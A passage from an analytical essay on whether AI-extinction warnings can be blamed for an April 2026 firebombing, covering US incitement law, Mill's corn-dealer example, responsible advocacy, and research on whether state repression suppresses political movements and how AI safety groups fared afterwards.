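After the firebombing, some critics blamed people who warn that AI could kill everyone. This claim is legally weak. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), an American government can punish advocacy of crime only if the speaker intends to produce "imminent lawless action" and is likely to succeed. An essay that predicts extinction in some future year and asks for a treaty falls far short of that standard. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the Supreme Court also held that a group is not liable for its members' violence unless the group shared or approved the unlawful aim.

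In *On Liberty*, Mill argues that a newspaper may say that corn dealers starve the poor. The state may punish someone who says the same thing to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house, because there the words are likely to cause immediate harm. By this standard, a book about extinction from AI is acceptable, but someone who read out its argument to armed men at Altman's gate could be guilty of incitement. A list of executives' home addresses attached to a call for killings, like the one that prosecutors attribute to Moreno-Gama, is much closer to the speech at the gate.

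Lawful speech can still be irresponsible. Critics such as Weiss-Blatt worry about frightened young followers, and a writer who believes the danger is real can take that worry seriously without hiding the belief. "This company's research could kill everyone, and Congress should stop it" gives readers something lawful to do, whereas months of repeating "This man is murdering your children" gives them much less. The first version loses some emotional force but keeps the whole argument for a law.

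It would be hard to suppress warnings that AI could cause extinction without also silencing the industry. In 2023 Altman and Amodei both signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. After the attack, Altman wrote that fear about AI is justified and suggested that a critical profile of him in *The New Yorker* might have contributed. He was guessing about the young man's motives, as were those who blamed Yudkowsky. The man may have been psychotic, so it may never be clear how much any article influenced him.

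### Whether repression works

Christian Davenport's review "State Repression and Political Order" (2007) found that studies had linked repression to more dissent, less dissent and no change. Much seems to depend on whom the state targets. Gary LaFree, Laura Dugan and Raven Korte (2009) examined six British measures against republican violence in Northern Ireland. Only one, a large military operation in 1972, was followed by a clear fall in attacks, and several were followed by a rise. Dugan and Erica Chenoweth (2012) found that Israeli repression between 1987 and 2004 generally did not reduce Palestinian terrorism, while conciliatory measures often did.

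Both conflicts involved large communities that could replace the people they lost. Small movements may be easier to break. Arson by the Earth Liberation Front became much rarer after Operation Backfire, and SHAC shut down in 2014 after British courts had also jailed its leaders. *How Social Movements Die* (2015), Davenport's study of the Republic of New Africa, a Black nationalist group in the United States, found that police raids and informers did much of their damage by making members suspect one another. AI campaigners are few and many already know each other, so a single informer could do them a lot of harm.

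The same cases suggest that repression also deters lawful protest. Five animal-rights activists told an American court that fear of the 2006 Act had stopped them from protesting legally. In *Blum v. Holder* (2014), an appeals court dismissed their case because the law did not forbid what they wanted to do. The ruling offers reassurance about the statute's scope, but it did not make the activists less afraid. In Britain, repression also had the opposite effect, as the ban on Palestine Action drew people who had never taken part in its raids into silent protests.

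There is little evidence so far that lawful AI groups lost access or support after April 2026. PauseAI and its American counterpart had to answer reporters' questions about a crime they had nothing to do with, which took up their time and perhaps lost them some goodwill. But in the months that followed, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed the pacing letter, Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, and more than 70 British lawmakers backed a ban.

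These events cannot show that the firebombing did no harm. The attack on Hugging Face in July gave people a new reason to fear AI, and support might have grown faster without the violence. Finding out would require comparing the groups' donations, membership and meetings with officials before and after 10 April, which no one seems to have done. Outsiders might also miss any loss, since a congressional aide who decides not to return a campaigner's call rarely explains why.
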